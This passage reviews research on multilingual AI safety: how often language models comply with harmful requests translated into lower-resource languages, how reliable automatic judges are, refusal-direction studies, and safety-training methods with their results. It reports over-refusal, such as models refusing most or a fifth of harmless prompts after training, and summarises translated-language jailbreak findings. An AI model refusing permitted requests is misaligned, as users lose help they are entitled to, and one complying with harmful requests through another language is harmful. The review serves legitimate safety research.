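|---|---|---|
| English | 7.0% | 4.6% |
| Korean | 11.3% | 5.9% |
| English, Korean setting | 10.9% | 6.7% |
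| Korean, Korean setting | 14.7% | 7.9% |

(The first two rows also include the prompts with no national setting, so the table compares languages fairly but settings only roughly.)

Refusals don't fully explain the gap, because most models' replies scored lower in Korean even when the models didn't refuse. Lee and colleagues interpret this as reduced harm, but it could also mean that the models write less detailed Korean, which would be a limit of ability more than a safeguard.

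The automatic judges were also less reliable in Korean. The team tried 14 models as judges, and 13 agreed less with human labels on the translated prompts than on the English originals. The exception was Kanana 2, a Korean model. Human labels on a sample of 97 tasks confirmed the direction of the language effect for all five models tested, but only two of the differences were statistically significant.

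Korean has plenty of data, so none of this shows what would happen in Zulu. But the team also reran MultiJail on 13 newer models and found average unsafe rates of 24.5% in the low-resource languages (Bengali, Swahili and Javanese) and 22.2% in the high-resource ones. They report that the difference is not significant (*p* = 0.24). That p-value can't come from simply comparing the replies, because with 81,900 of them, a 2.3-point gap would be far beyond chance.

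The gap was concentrated in three of the thirteen models. Llama 3.1 8B was 17.4 points less safe in the low-resource languages, EXAONE 3.5 7.8B was 9.4 points less safe and Mistral Large 3 was 8.8. The other ten had an average gap of about zero, with the largest at 2.8 points for Gemini 3 Pro. This matches the split between open and closed models in the study by Atil and colleagues, except that several open models now show no gap either. However, MultiJail has been public since 2023, so developers may have trained on its requests. A gap that has closed on MultiJail could therefore remain on new requests.

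### Is missing evaluation a cause?

Researchers often list poor evaluation among the causes of weak protection outside English. Poor evaluation can mean that gaps stay unfixed because nobody tests for them, that bad tests exaggerate the gaps, or that bad tests hide them. There is direct evidence that bad tests both exaggerate and hide gaps. The claim that untested gaps stay unfixed is plausible, but the evidence is mostly circumstantial.

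The Bengali mistranslations clearly exaggerate the gap, and so does careless reporting. In *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, a review of 50 studies, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) repeat the 79% success rate against GPT-4 without mentioning that the attacker had four languages to try. They also cite Atil and colleagues as finding that low-resource languages remain more vulnerable to jailbreak templates, although Telugu was the safest language with both templates in that study.

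Averages can hide a gap between languages. Yong and colleagues took XSafety's 2023 results and listed each model's worst score alongside its average. The open model Vicuna gave safe replies 69% of the time on average, but only 18% in Bengali. ChatGPT had a higher average than Google's PaLM 2 (86% against 82%) but a lower worst score (63% against 70%). Llama 2 has no scores for Arabic or Bengali, so its worst score, 64%, looks slightly better than ChatGPT's, which comes from Bengali.

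Automatic judges can hide even more. In the joint exercise by national institutes, human annotation showed that the automatic judge had missed most of one model's unacceptable replies in Japanese. Few researchers check for this in several languages or guard against it. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) surveys 33 papers that used language models as judges, four of them on safety or toxicity. Only one of the 33 combined verdicts from different judges. According to the survey, judges also often overestimate how well models do in low-resource languages, which in a safety test would mean passing unsafe replies.

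Measurement error can widen or narrow the measured gap, so nobody can subtract a fixed share of it as error. Mistranslation can make a language look less safe than it is, while a lenient judge or an attack tuned in English can make it look safer.

Untested gaps may stay unfixed, and the literature surveys do show that testing is uneven. Yong and colleagues found 218 safety papers from 2020 to 2024, after removing unrelated ones, and 169 of them covered only English. Chinese came second, with about a tenth as many papers as English. Afrikaans appears in only one paper, which also covers about 30 other languages. Yong and colleagues describe a widening gap, and it did widen in absolute terms, with English-only papers leading by 5 in 2020 and by 83 in 2024. But the whole field grew, and the share of papers covering any other language was 22% from 2020 to 2023 and 23% in 2024, so the imbalance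 persisted without getting proportionally worse.

The survey covers only papers from computational linguistics venues that have "safe" or "safety" in the abstract. Because it counts publications, it would also miss a company's unpublished tests of its models in Hausa.

Lemofouet and colleagues searched more widely, starting from about 1,500 records, and found that most benchmarks still rely on translation. For African languages they name only three benchmarks, one on refusals in four West African languages, one on truthfulness, and UbuntuGuard, and they omit TukaBench. They describe a reinforcing cycle in which models learn too little of a language for safety training to work well, and poor benchmarks hide the damage. This hypothesis is reasonable, but the review cites no study that tests it. The review is also limited because it includes only work published in English and used a language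 model, Claude Sonnet, for part of the screening.

Scarce data would produce the same pattern. A language with little text and few researchers will have few safety tests and weak safety training, even if the lack of tests does no harm itself. After researchers published GPT-4's failures in Bengali, its successors did much better in that language. This could be because testing led to fixes or because the newer models know more Bengali.

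A better test would follow pairs of languages over several generations of models. The two languages in each pair would have similar amounts of data, but public benchmarks would include only one of them. If refusals improved faster in the benchmarked language, that would be evidence that testing itself makes a difference. No one seems to have done this yet.

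## Whether safety training in English carries over to other languages

A model may refuse less often in Igbo because its pre-training, the first stage in which it learns language by predicting ordinary text, included too little Igbo for it to understand the request well. Or it may understand Igbo well enough but have seen few refusals in Igbo during safety training, so that it depends on whatever carries over from English. Both are shortages of data, but they would lead to different behaviour and need different remedies.

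| | Too little of the language in pre-training | Too little safety training in the language |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests | Many garbled or off-target replies | Useful replies |
| Harmful requests | Few refusals, and many replies that do no harm only because they are useless | Few refusals, and harmful replies about as useful as in English |
| Adding safety examples in the language | Helps little | Helps a lot |
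| Adding ordinary text in the language | Helps | Helps little |

Languages rarely fit neatly into one column, because those with little ordinary text usually have even less safety data. Heavy token splitting, a rival cause, would look much like the first column. A simple comparison of unsafe rates can't distinguish between the two columns. Gaikwad acknowledges that the laptop test could not show how much weak pre-training, bad translation, judging errors and cultural differences each contributed to its failures.

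### Useless replies that pass as safe

Poor understanding is easiest to look for in replies to harmless requests. When Akinode and colleagues gave chatbots harmless prompts, refusal rates did not differ clearly between English and the African languages, but off-target replies were more common in the African languages. This fits the first column. The amount of data does not fully explain off-target replies, though. Harmful prompts in Igbo drew many more of them than harmful prompts in Chichewa, although both languages are in the benchmark's lowest resource tier.

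*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) tested ten models on 296 harmful requests, each of which included the address of a web page containing help with the task. The model decided whether to open the page, then wrote an answer. The language of the request varied, while the page stayed in English. The low-resource languages were Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole.

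| Models | Page opened, English | Page opened, low-resource | Harmful answer once opened, English | Harmful answer once opened, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four open, 3–14B | 61.7% | 92.1% | 64.3% | 52.7% |
| Two open, 27–31B | 33.1% | 39.9% | 56.0% | 62.8% |
| Four closed | 39.1% | 70.9% | 46.5% | 60.7% |

All three groups opened more pages outside English, but the small models then gave fewer harmful answers, mainly on requests they had failed to understand. In the most extreme case, Llama 3.2 3B opened the page for 98% of the Swahili requests and 64% of the English ones, but only 11% of its Swahili answers were harmful, compared with 40% in English. Claude Sonnet 4's rate of harmful answers instead rose from 21% in English to 77% in Igbo.

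An automated audit of the small models' harmless answers found a similar problem even in Chinese and Hindi, which have plenty of data. When the models had to answer in one of those languages, only 40% of their harmless answers were real refusals. Another 51.5% either cited language difficulties or were unusable.

The closed models look more like the second column. They opened about 95% of the pages for harmless requests in both English and Igbo, but the share they opened for harmful requests rose from 39% in English to 73% in Igbo. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model can recognise and open a web address without understanding the Igbo around it, and the page then supplies the harmful material in English. However, the closed models also retrieved more in Igbo when the harmful request contained no address, which is harder to do without some understanding of the request.

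### Training Llama 2 in ten languages

A more direct test is to add safety training in a language and see whether it helps. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) did this in *The Language Barrier* with Llama 2 7B, which is now several generations old. They took Anthropic's public HH-RLHF data, which pairs prompts with better and worse replies, and machine-translated it from English into four high-resource languages (Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French) and five low-resource ones (Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Urdu and Halh, a form of Mongolian). This gave them the same examples in all ten languages.

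They first fine-tuned the model to imitate the good replies. Then they applied reinforcement learning, in which a separate reward model scores the chatbot's replies and training favours high-scoring ones. For comparison, they tested Meta's own chat version of Llama 2. The harmful rate in the table leaves out irrelevant replies, which the last two columns reflect.

| Llama 2 7B | Harmful, high-resource | Harmful, low-resource | Relevant, high-resource | Relevant, low-resource |
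|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 77.4% | 80.4% | 33.0% | 24.8% |
| Fine-tuned in ten languages | 57.4% | 70.6% | 37.8% | 28.2% |
| Reinforcement learning added | 66.0% | 78.0% | 33.8% | 23.6% |
| Meta's chat version | 35.6% | 57.0% | 90.8% | 36.8% |

Shen and colleagues concluded, largely by elimination, that the gap came from pre-training, which had taught the model too little of the low-resource languages for safety training to work. Before safety training, the model was about equally harmful in high- and low-resource languages. The gap opened during safety training, but a shortage of examples could not explain it because every language had the same number. Fine-tuning on a single low-resource language didn't help that language either. The reward model, which should score the better of two replies higher, did so 63% of the time in the high-resource languages and 49% in the low-resource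 ones, which is about chance.

The argument does not account for bad translation. NLLB-1.3B, a fairly small open model, translated the examples. If its Kamba translations were poor, they would have taught little to any model, even one that knew Kamba well.

A direct test supports the pre-training explanation less strongly than the paper suggests. The test used ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with further pre-training on many languages. After the same safety fine-tuning, ALMA's harmful rate in the low-resource languages was 68.2%, compared with 70.6% for ordinary Llama 2. Its rate in the high-resource languages was also 2.4 points lower, at 55.0% compared with 57.4%, so the gap between the two groups stayed at 13.2 points.

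The last two columns are better evidence of poor understanding. Only 37% of the chat version's replies in low-resource languages were relevant. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of *all* replies that were harmful, roughly 32% in the high-resource languages and 21% in the low-resource ones. By that measure, Hausa and Kamba speakers look better protected than French speakers, because the model so rarely gave them relevant replies.

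In 2023, Wang and colleagues also credited pre-training for non-English safety, because the chat version of Llama 2 was less safe than Vicuna in English but safer in other languages. Vicuna is built on the first Llama, a weaker base model. But the two models also had different safety training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the base model.

Training a model further on text in another language can even weaken its safety. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Upadhayay and Behzadan in which this happened to safety-trained models fine-tuned on harmless data in new or invented languages.

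### English-only training that did carry over

Five months after *The Language Barrier*, *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (Li, Yong and Bach, 2024) reported a much more encouraging result. Li, Yong and Bach trained several models on 24,576 English prompts, each with a toxic continuation and a harmless one. They used direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of the harmless continuation relative to the toxic one. They then had each model continue toxic prompts in 17 languages, 25 times per prompt, and measured how often at least one of the 25 continuations was toxic. This rate fell from 46.8% to 3.9% for mGPT, a small multilingual model, and from 64.2% to 20.1% for Llama 3 8B.

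They also found out why the English training carried over to other languages in mGPT. Of the model's 196,608 neurons (small units that each respond to some pattern in the text), 36 both promoted toxic words and were active on toxic prompts. Some of these 36 promoted words with the same meaning in several languages at once. Damping all 36 lowered the average toxicity score across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032. The English training had also damped them.

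This conflicts with Shen and colleagues' findings less than it first appears to. A model can avoid toxic text by suppressing certain words, but to refuse a request it has to work out what the request is for. None of the 17 languages is low-resource, because the automatic toxicity scorer did not support any low-resource languages. Transfer was weakest in the languages on which mGPT had the least pre-training, such as Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech. Across languages, the reduction in toxicity correlated strongly (*r* = 0.73) with how well sentences could be matched to their English translations using mGPT's internal states. So English training carried over further where pre-training had given the model similar representations of English and the other language.

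A successor study, *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026), tests refusals themselves. The researchers started with versions of Llama 3.1 that no longer refused reliably because other developers had removed that behaviour. They trained these models on 2,889 English examples in which a refusal is marked as preferable to a harmful answer, then tested them in 12 official EU languages. The table gives attack success rates for English and three of the languages with less data.

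| | Llama 8B, before | Llama 8B, after | Llama 70B, before | Llama 70B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 74.7% | 0.9% | 81.1% | under 0.1% |
| Latvian | 53.9% | 6.2% | 57.3% | 7.5% |
| Slovak | 62.1% | 3.6% | 72.1% | 13.5% |
| Slovenian | 58.2% | 2.1% | 73.3% | 19.8% |

Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that training in English alone is not enough, which is fair because a fifth of the attacks still work in Slovenian afterwards. But even in Slovenian, English training cut the attack success rate by nearly three-quarters. For the 8B model, English examples protected better against attacks in Latvian than Latvian examples did, with attack success rates of 6.2% and 8.1% respectively. The same was true of Polish, Slovak and Lithuanian. Training only on Latvian left the attack success rate in English at 35%.

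These results probably make transfer look easier than it would be for a new model. Meta had already trained these models to refuse, and removing that behaviour may have left much of what they had learned intact, so the English examples perhaps restored an old ability. The training and test prompts also came from the same generator and covered the same kinds of harm.

The larger model surprisingly did worse outside English, possibly because the 8B model often stopped answering in the user's language after the English training. In German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian, the share of replies in the right language fell by nearly 40%. The model may have been falling back on the language in which it learned to refuse, as with the Telugu prompts in the joint exercise.

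*Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) reports that after training on several high-resource languages instead of English alone, Gemma 2 9B had an attack success rate of about 1% on translated AdvBench requests. After the same kind of training, Qwen3 8B's rate was 6% on those requests and 23% on MultiJail. The gaps that remain after such training can evidently vary widely by model and by set of requests.

### Whether languages share a refusal direction

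If English training creates one refusal mechanism for every language, the refusal direction should be similar across languages. This direction is the difference between a model's mean internal states on harmful and on harmless prompts at a given layer. Researchers can compute it separately from English, German and Thai prompts, for example, and compare the results by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two directions are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and negative if they point in roughly opposite ways.

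*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* compares refusal directions across 14 languages. The directions were approximately parallel, and in Llama 3.1 8B their similarity peaked at around layer 12. The languages differed in how cleanly harmful and harmless prompts formed separate clusters. On a scale where 1 is perfect separation, Llama scored 0.50 in English, 0.22 in German and 0.23 in Chinese. The team sees this weaker separation as a key reason why translated attacks work.

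Yoruba fits that explanation badly. Llama complied with 83% of the harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German, but Yoruba had a better separation score (0.32) than German. The team attributes Yoruba's score to unusually compact clusters.

Before computing the directions, the team also dropped the harmful prompts that a model was not inclined to refuse. This has little effect in German, but in Yoruba it leaves only a minority of the prompts, those the model already tended to refuse, so it is less surprising that the Yoruba direction resembles the English one. The title claims universality only for "safety-aligned" languages, and the team warns that the finding may not extend to languages with extremely little data.

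Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language of the 14. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) added Belarusian, Tajik and Bashkir (a Turkic language of Russia) and measured Qwen2.5 14B. The language classes are those of Joshi and colleagues, in which class 5 has the most data.

| Language | Class | Harmful requests answered | Separation score |
|---|---|---|---|
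| English | 5 | 4.9% | 0.36 |
| Belarusian | 3 | 24.7% | 0.17 |
| Yoruba | 2 | 61.5% | 0.09 |
| Tajik | 1 | 92.0% | 0.07 |
| Bashkir | 1 | 87.9% | 0.05 |

Here separation does follow refusal closely. The Belarusian direction was close to the English one, while the other three diverged from it. At layer 30, which Ivanova had selected for English, the Bashkir direction was almost at a right angle to the English one (a cosine of about −0.01). Similarity to English peaked at layers 35–40 for Bashkir and 20–25 for Tajik, so measuring at one fixed layer can miss a signal at other layers. However, a search through dozens of layers will always find a peak somewhere. The study covers one model, and Ivanova checked the translations through Russian, Turkish and Persian, with the least confidence in the Bashkir.

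### Four African languages

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (August 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion to the universality paper. The team built LoDNA, a set of harmful or sensitive questions in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Each question has a literal translation, which native speakers corrected, and a localised version, which they rewrote to sound natural. One Swahili pair differs only in the word for "fake", which is *bandia* in the literal version and the more colloquial *feki* in the localised one.

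For each language, the team computed a direction *r*ₗ by subtracting the mean state on safe texts from the mean state on harmful questions. They then measured how much of the English direction, *r*ₑₙ, it recovers:

retained component = 100 × (*r*ₗ · *r*ₑₙ) ÷ (*r*ₑₙ · *r*ₑₙ)

With only two dimensions, suppose the English direction is (4, 0) and the Swahili one is (1, 2). The top of the fraction is 1 × 4 + 2 × 0 = 4 and the bottom is 4 × 4 = 16, so Swahili retains 25%. A language with the same direction and strength as English would retain 100%. A negative value means that harmful questions lie *lower* along the English direction than safe texts do. The results for literal translations, at layer 16 of each model, are:

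| | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 27.3% | −7.4% | −1.1% |
| Twi | 5.8% | 3.7% | 8.6% |
| Hausa | −1.6% | −0.6% | 1.0% |
| Amharic | −7.4% | 2.1% | −1.2% |

Llama retains 27% of the English signal in Swahili and none in Hausa, while Qwen2.5 retains 1% in Hausa and none in Swahili, so neither the language nor the model alone explains the difference. Native speakers who read the replies also found Llama's refusals better in Swahili than in the other three languages, which is consistent with the geometry in this case.

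Localising the questions made little difference. The figure for Swahili in Llama rose from 27.3% to 27.7%, and the literal and localised directions had cosine similarities of 0.95 or more. Some of that similarity arises because the team subtracted the same safe texts from both.

Those safe texts are the study's main weakness. The English ones come from a dataset of safety prompts, the Swahili and Hausa ones from a collection of general instructions, and the Twi ones from a corpus of translated sentences. The Twi direction therefore reflects both the difference between harmful and safe text and the difference between a question and an ordinary sentence. It could match the English direction poorly even if the model detected harm equally well in both languages.

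The study's evidence about behaviour is also limited. The models assigned an average probability of only about 1% to a set of stock refusals such as "I'm sorry" and its equivalents, but a list of stock phrases could easily miss other refusals. For example, when asked in Swahili to help open a fake bank account, Llama replied that it was not able to open bank accounts.

The team argues that models understand these requests but fail to connect them to refusal. Its main example is Mistral's reply to a request in Swahili to find a buyer for stolen goods. The main text describes the reply as coherent Swahili that knowingly complies, but according to the note beside the published example, Mistral did not understand the literal version of the request and only partly understood the localised one. If the note is right, the reply is not good evidence that models understand these requests.

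### Whether the two findings conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from what each team measured. The universality paper mostly covers languages in which models already refuse, leaves out prompts the models were unlikely to refuse, and picks the layer where the direction works best. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety* covers four languages with weak protection, keeps all the prompts and fixes the layer in advance. Both teams compared directions only in models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, so their results may not hold for much larger models.

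In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) tested 23 languages, including Swahili and Amharic, in two of the same models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and in Gemma 2 9B. The models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in the high-resource languages but 43.9% in the low-resource ones, where they also refused 9.8% of harmless prompts. The researchers used ten high-resource languages to compute one direction in the models' internal states, then scored every prompt by how far its internal state extended along that direction. Harmful prompts still tended to score higher than harmless ones, with an AUC above 0.85 in most languages and far above chance in all of them. But harmful prompts scored lower in the low-resource languages than in the high-resource ones, so fewer reached the range in which the models refuse.

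A low retained component and a high AUC can both be right, because a weak signal can still rank prompts well. Suppose harmful English prompts score 10 on average, harmless ones score 0, and the model refuses anything above 5. In Amharic, harmful prompts score about 3 and harmless ones about 1, with hardly any overlap. The AUC for Amharic is nearly perfect, yet the model refuses nothing. The retained component is the gap between harmful and harmless scores in Amharic divided by the same gap in English, which is (3 − 1) ÷ (10 − 0) = 20%.

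A negative retained component is harder to reconcile with a high AUC. In Qwen2.5, harmful Amharic questions lay slightly below the safe texts on the English direction, while Aziz and colleagues found harmful prompts above harmless ones. The layers are nearly the same (16 and 15), so the difference most likely comes from the choice of texts. Aziz and colleagues used translations of the same harmless prompts in every language, so their comparison between languages is more trustworthy.

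Their AUCs probably overstate how well the models distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, though. The harmful prompts come from attack benchmarks and the harmless ones from a general instruction dataset, so a model can partly separate them by topic. When Ifebi and colleagues paired each harmful request with a harmless one that had the same sentence structure, their probe's performance fell close to chance in the later layers for Yoruba and Zulu. In the languages they handle worst, models may represent a prompt's topic, such as weapons, without representing what the prompt asks for.

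Strengthening the English refusal signal inside a model also makes it refuse more harmful requests in other languages. In Ivanova's test, this cut compliance with such requests from 24% to 1% in Belarusian, from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. Aziz and colleagues found that the signal had to be strengthened more for low-resource languages than for high-resource ones, and some harmful prompts still got through. Strengthening the signal can also make a model refuse harmless prompts, so the extra refusals in Bashkir don't prove that the model recognised the harm.

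The two kinds of scarcity therefore seem to matter in different languages. In Slovenian or Belarusian, open models understand most requests and English safety training largely carries over, so a modest amount of safety data might close the remaining gap. In Bashkir, Kamba or Twi, small models often lack the understanding that safety training would build on. Swahili and Amharic fall in between, and which scarcity matters more there depends heavily on the model.

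## Trials of safety training in more languages

Researchers have tried to make models refuse more reliably outside English by training them on examples translated from English and on text written directly in the other language. They have also tried using the model's own behaviour in English as the training target.

### Translated examples

In 2023, Deng and colleagues tested a simple version called Self-Defence. They prepared 50 English examples, 15 with a harmful request and a safe reply and 35 with an ordinary question and a useful answer. ChatGPT translated these into the nine other MultiJail languages, and the team fine-tuned ChatGPT on all 500 examples. Fine-tuning of this kind makes the example replies more probable by minimising the average of −log P(reply | request) over the examples.

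After safety training that included 15 harmful requests per language, ChatGPT's average rate of unsafe responses outside English fell from 10.2% to 4.0%. That is a large drop for so few examples, but the training covered every language in the test, so the trial did not show whether the improvement extends to other languages. Raising the share of harmful requests in the training data made the model safer but less accurate on general questions.

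In 2026 Neuwinger and colleagues used about 800 times as many examples. They turned 2,000 harmful English requests into templates with placeholders, as they had for their test, and produced about 409,000 safety examples in English and 43 other languages. Half of the examples were harmless requests that the model should answer. They fine-tuned on these examples and 1.85 million general instructions, then applied direct preference optimisation (DPO) to pairs of better and worse replies. The table gives the share of translated HarmBench requests that drew unsafe replies.

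| Model | 43 trained languages, before | After | 16 untrained languages, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.2% | 1.1% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 24.3% | 2.8% | 15.1% | 3.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0% | 2.0% | 16.0% | 2.1% |

Results in the untrained languages were almost as good as in the trained ones. But the untrained languages include Catalan, Galician and Bosnian, which closely resemble the trained languages Spanish, Portuguese and Croatian. In Hausa, a harder test, the unsafe rate fell from 19.4% to 6.0% for Olmo and from 8.7% to 3.6% for Llama, but only from 11.1% to 6.9% for Apertus.

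In one trained language, Amharic, Olmo's unsafe rate rose from 5.8% to 23.1%. Before the training, the model may have been too poor at Amharic to give harmful help, and the training may have improved its ability to answer in Amharic more than its tendency to refuse.

### Examples written in the language itself

Translated data misses slang and local insults. In *Safe at the Margins*, Lim, Khoo and colleagues (2025) instead used Singaporean forum posts written in Singlish, an English creole influenced by Chinese, Malay and Tamil. They put the posts into conversational templates and had GPT-4o write refusals for the toxic ones. They then trained SEA-Lion, a version of Llama 3 8B adapted to Southeast Asian languages, on 25,000 examples, half of them harmless.

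They compared ordinary fine-tuning, DPO and Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from single replies marked good or bad. DPO needs a good and a bad reply to the same prompt, and they had such pairs only for the toxic prompts.

| Training | Toxic replies to toxic prompts | Toxic prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5% | 9.3% | 0.2% |
| Fine-tuning | 9.8% | 98.5% | 1.2% |
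| DPO | 7.4% | 92.7% | 69.4% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 8.1% | 99.4% | 24.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then KTO | 8.7% | 99.6% | 1.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then KTO on toxic prompts only | 8.4% | 99.3% | 30.6% |

DPO alone has one of the lowest toxicity rates, but the chatbot it produces refuses most harmless prompts. The last two rows suggest that the problem is mainly the training data. When KTO was also trained only on toxic prompts, it did even worse than DPO after the same fine-tuning (30.6% against 24.0%). A model trained only on toxic prompts can always improve its score by refusing more.

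The abstract reports a 99% reduction in toxicity, but the table gives 83% (from 50.5% to 8.7%). The toxicity figures are also doubtful. If the best model refused 99.6% of the toxic prompts and 8.7% of its replies were labelled toxic, then at least 8.3% of its replies were refusals labelled toxic. The toxicity classifier probably flagged these refusals because they repeated offensive words.

Krasnodębska and colleagues also avoided translating the requests. They had language models write harmful requests, refusals and harmful answers directly in 12 European languages, giving 2,889 training examples in each. The team started with Llama models that no longer refused reliably and trained them with DPO. The table gives the average attack success rate in the six languages with less data (Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian).

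| Training languages | Examples | Llama 8B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59.0% | 68.7% |
| English | 2,889 | 3.3% | 9.1% |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 3.9% | 5.2% |
| All 12 | 34,668 | 6.0% | 0.8% |

For the 70B model, adding the six languages themselves helped a lot. Doubling the number of examples could explain some of that gain, but the sixfold increase from English to six high-resource languages had helped much less. For the 8B model, training on more languages was slightly worse than training on English alone.

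Neuwinger and colleagues tested a Llama 3.1 8B model trained on this data on MultiJail and found an unsafe rate of essentially zero, even in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, which the data does not cover. The safety training may have transferred very well to these languages, or the model may be refusing too much. The training data contains no harmless requests, and the same omission taught the Singlish models to refuse too much. Krasnodębska and colleagues tested general knowledge and fluency, which would not show whether the model refuses harmless requests that sound harmful.

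None of these trials seems to have trained the same model on equal amounts of translated and native data, so it is unclear how much native text helps. Translation quality appears to matter. In *MPO*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B on data translated by three models of increasing size, and the results of most training methods varied considerably with the translation model.

### Pulling other languages towards English

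Zhao and colleagues propose multilingual reward gap optimisation (MPO), a method meant to cope with bad translations. It uses the model's preference for safe replies in English as the standard for other languages. They took 100 harmful English prompts, paired the model's refusal of each with a harmful reply from an existing dataset, and translated everything into six languages with Google Translate.

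For a prompt *x* with a safe reply *s* and an unsafe reply *u*, the safety margin is

*g* = (1/|*s*|) log P(*s* | *x*) − (1/|*u*|) log P(*u* | *x*)

where |*s*| and |*u*| are the numbers of tokens in the replies. Dividing by length matters because refusals are usually short and harmful replies long. Training then minimises the average of

(β*g*ₜ − *g*ₑₙ)² + ‖*h* − *h*₀‖²

- *g*ₜ is the margin in the target language, which training changes.
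- *g*ₑₙ is the margin for the same prompt in English, measured on the original model and then held fixed.
- β is a scaling factor, set to 1 for Llama.
- *h* is the model's internal state at the end of the English prompt, and *h*₀ is the same state in the original model. This term penalises changes to how the model processes English.

Before training, Llama 3.1 8B had an average margin of 1.58 in English and 0.04 in Bengali. In English, a typical token in the safe reply was therefore about 4.9 times as probable as one in the unsafe reply (e^1.58 ≈ 4.9), but in Bengali the two were nearly equal (e^0.04 ≈ 1.04). A prompt with these margins adds (0.04 − 1.58)² ≈ 2.4 to the first term. Training reduces this amount by widening the Bengali margin.

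After training, Llama's average attack success rate on MultiJail fell from 31.9% to 6.0%, with final rates of 12.4% in Bengali and 10.8% in Swahili. DPO on the same data lowered the average to 14.7% and barely changed the rate in Swahili (37.8% to 37.1%). Using the margin in Bengali as the target for the other languages raised the average from 31.9% to 58.2%.

Lemofouet and colleagues describe MPO as consistently better than its rivals, but other teams have had mixed results with it. Two of those teams were proposing their own methods, in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) and *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The table gives average failure rates. Bu's team used requests from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset, and the others used MultiJail.

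| Tested by | Model | Before MPO | After MPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 31.9% | 6.0% |
| Qin and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 21.2% | 11.8% |
| Qin and colleagues | Qwen3 8B | 21.7% | 12.4% |
| Bu and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B | 40.5% | 34.5% |
| Bu and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B | 18.2% | 21.1% |
| Neuwinger and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 3.3% | 3.9% |

The first and last rows cover the same model and benchmark, but their starting rates differ tenfold, probably because Zhao's team counted irrelevant replies as successful attacks while Neuwinger's counted only unsafe ones. Much of MPO's gain may therefore come from turning irrelevant replies into clear refusals, which is useful but prevents little harm. The judges also differed, and Neuwinger's may have been lenient, since Lee and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B was 17 points less safe in MultiJail's low-resource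 languages than in its high-resource ones.

With Gemma, MPO made replies safer in Pashto and Kurdish, the two weakest languages, and less safe in the other eight, including English.

Qin and colleagues train without example replies. A frozen copy of the model, the teacher, receives a harmful request in, say, Bengali, along with the English original and an instruction to reason in English and answer in Bengali. The student, the copy being trained, receives only the Bengali request. Training moves the student's probabilities for each next token towards the teacher's, with extra weight on tokens where the teacher is confident and the student's prediction differs.

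The training data was in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali. In Swahili, which was not among them, the training cut Llama 3 8B's failure rate on MultiJail from 69.5% to 4.1%, while ordinary fine-tuning left it at 50.8% and DPO at 53.3%. Qwen3 8B's failure rate in Swahili fell only from 94.9% to 63.8%. After training, 57.1% of its replies were invalid and 6.7% were unsafe. The model decided in its English reasoning to refuse but then failed to write the refusal in Swahili, so weak pre-training limited what safety training could achieve.

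Bu and colleagues also need only translated requests. They add a term to ordinary safety training that makes the model's internal states for all translations of a request point the same way. On Gemma 2 9B, the share of safe replies in Kurdish was 18.9% before training, 16.6% after DPO alone, and 95.0% after DPO with the extra term. However, the training languages included Kurdish, and the training and test requests came from the same dataset.

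Whether a model should do its safety reasoning in English is not settled. In a five-week project, *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not “Just Translate the Prompt”*, Al Sahili (2026) reports that translating the reasoning in the training examples worked better than English-only training, often even on English tests.

### Side effects

Safety training can make a model refuse too much or lose other abilities. Neuwinger and colleagues measured both effects at each stage. "Harmless refused" is the average share of harmless versions of the HarmBench requests that the model refused in languages other than English. The maths score is from GSM8K, an English test of school maths problems.

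| Model and stage | Unsafe replies | Harmless refused | Maths score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before | 15.9% | 4.5% | 84.0% |
| Fine-tuned | 1.7% | 14.1% | 67.9% |
| DPO added | 2.0% | 5.3% | 68.5% |
| Olmo 3 7B, before | 21.5% | 2.7% | 83.0% |
| Fine-tuned | 4.3% | 28.4% | 75.6% |
| DPO added | 2.9% | 19.8% | 76.2% |
| Apertus 8B, before | 10.3% | 10.3% | 63.3% |
| Fine-tuned | 3.0% | 13.4% | 50.3% |
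| DPO added | 1.4% | 6.3% | 51.4% |

In this trial, DPO reduced refusals of harmless requests, whereas with Singlish it increased them. The training pairs explain the difference. For Apertus, 53,184 of the 58,272 pairs came from harmless requests, with a helpful answer preferred to a refusal. Olmo still ended up refusing a fifth of the harmless requests, seven times as many as before.

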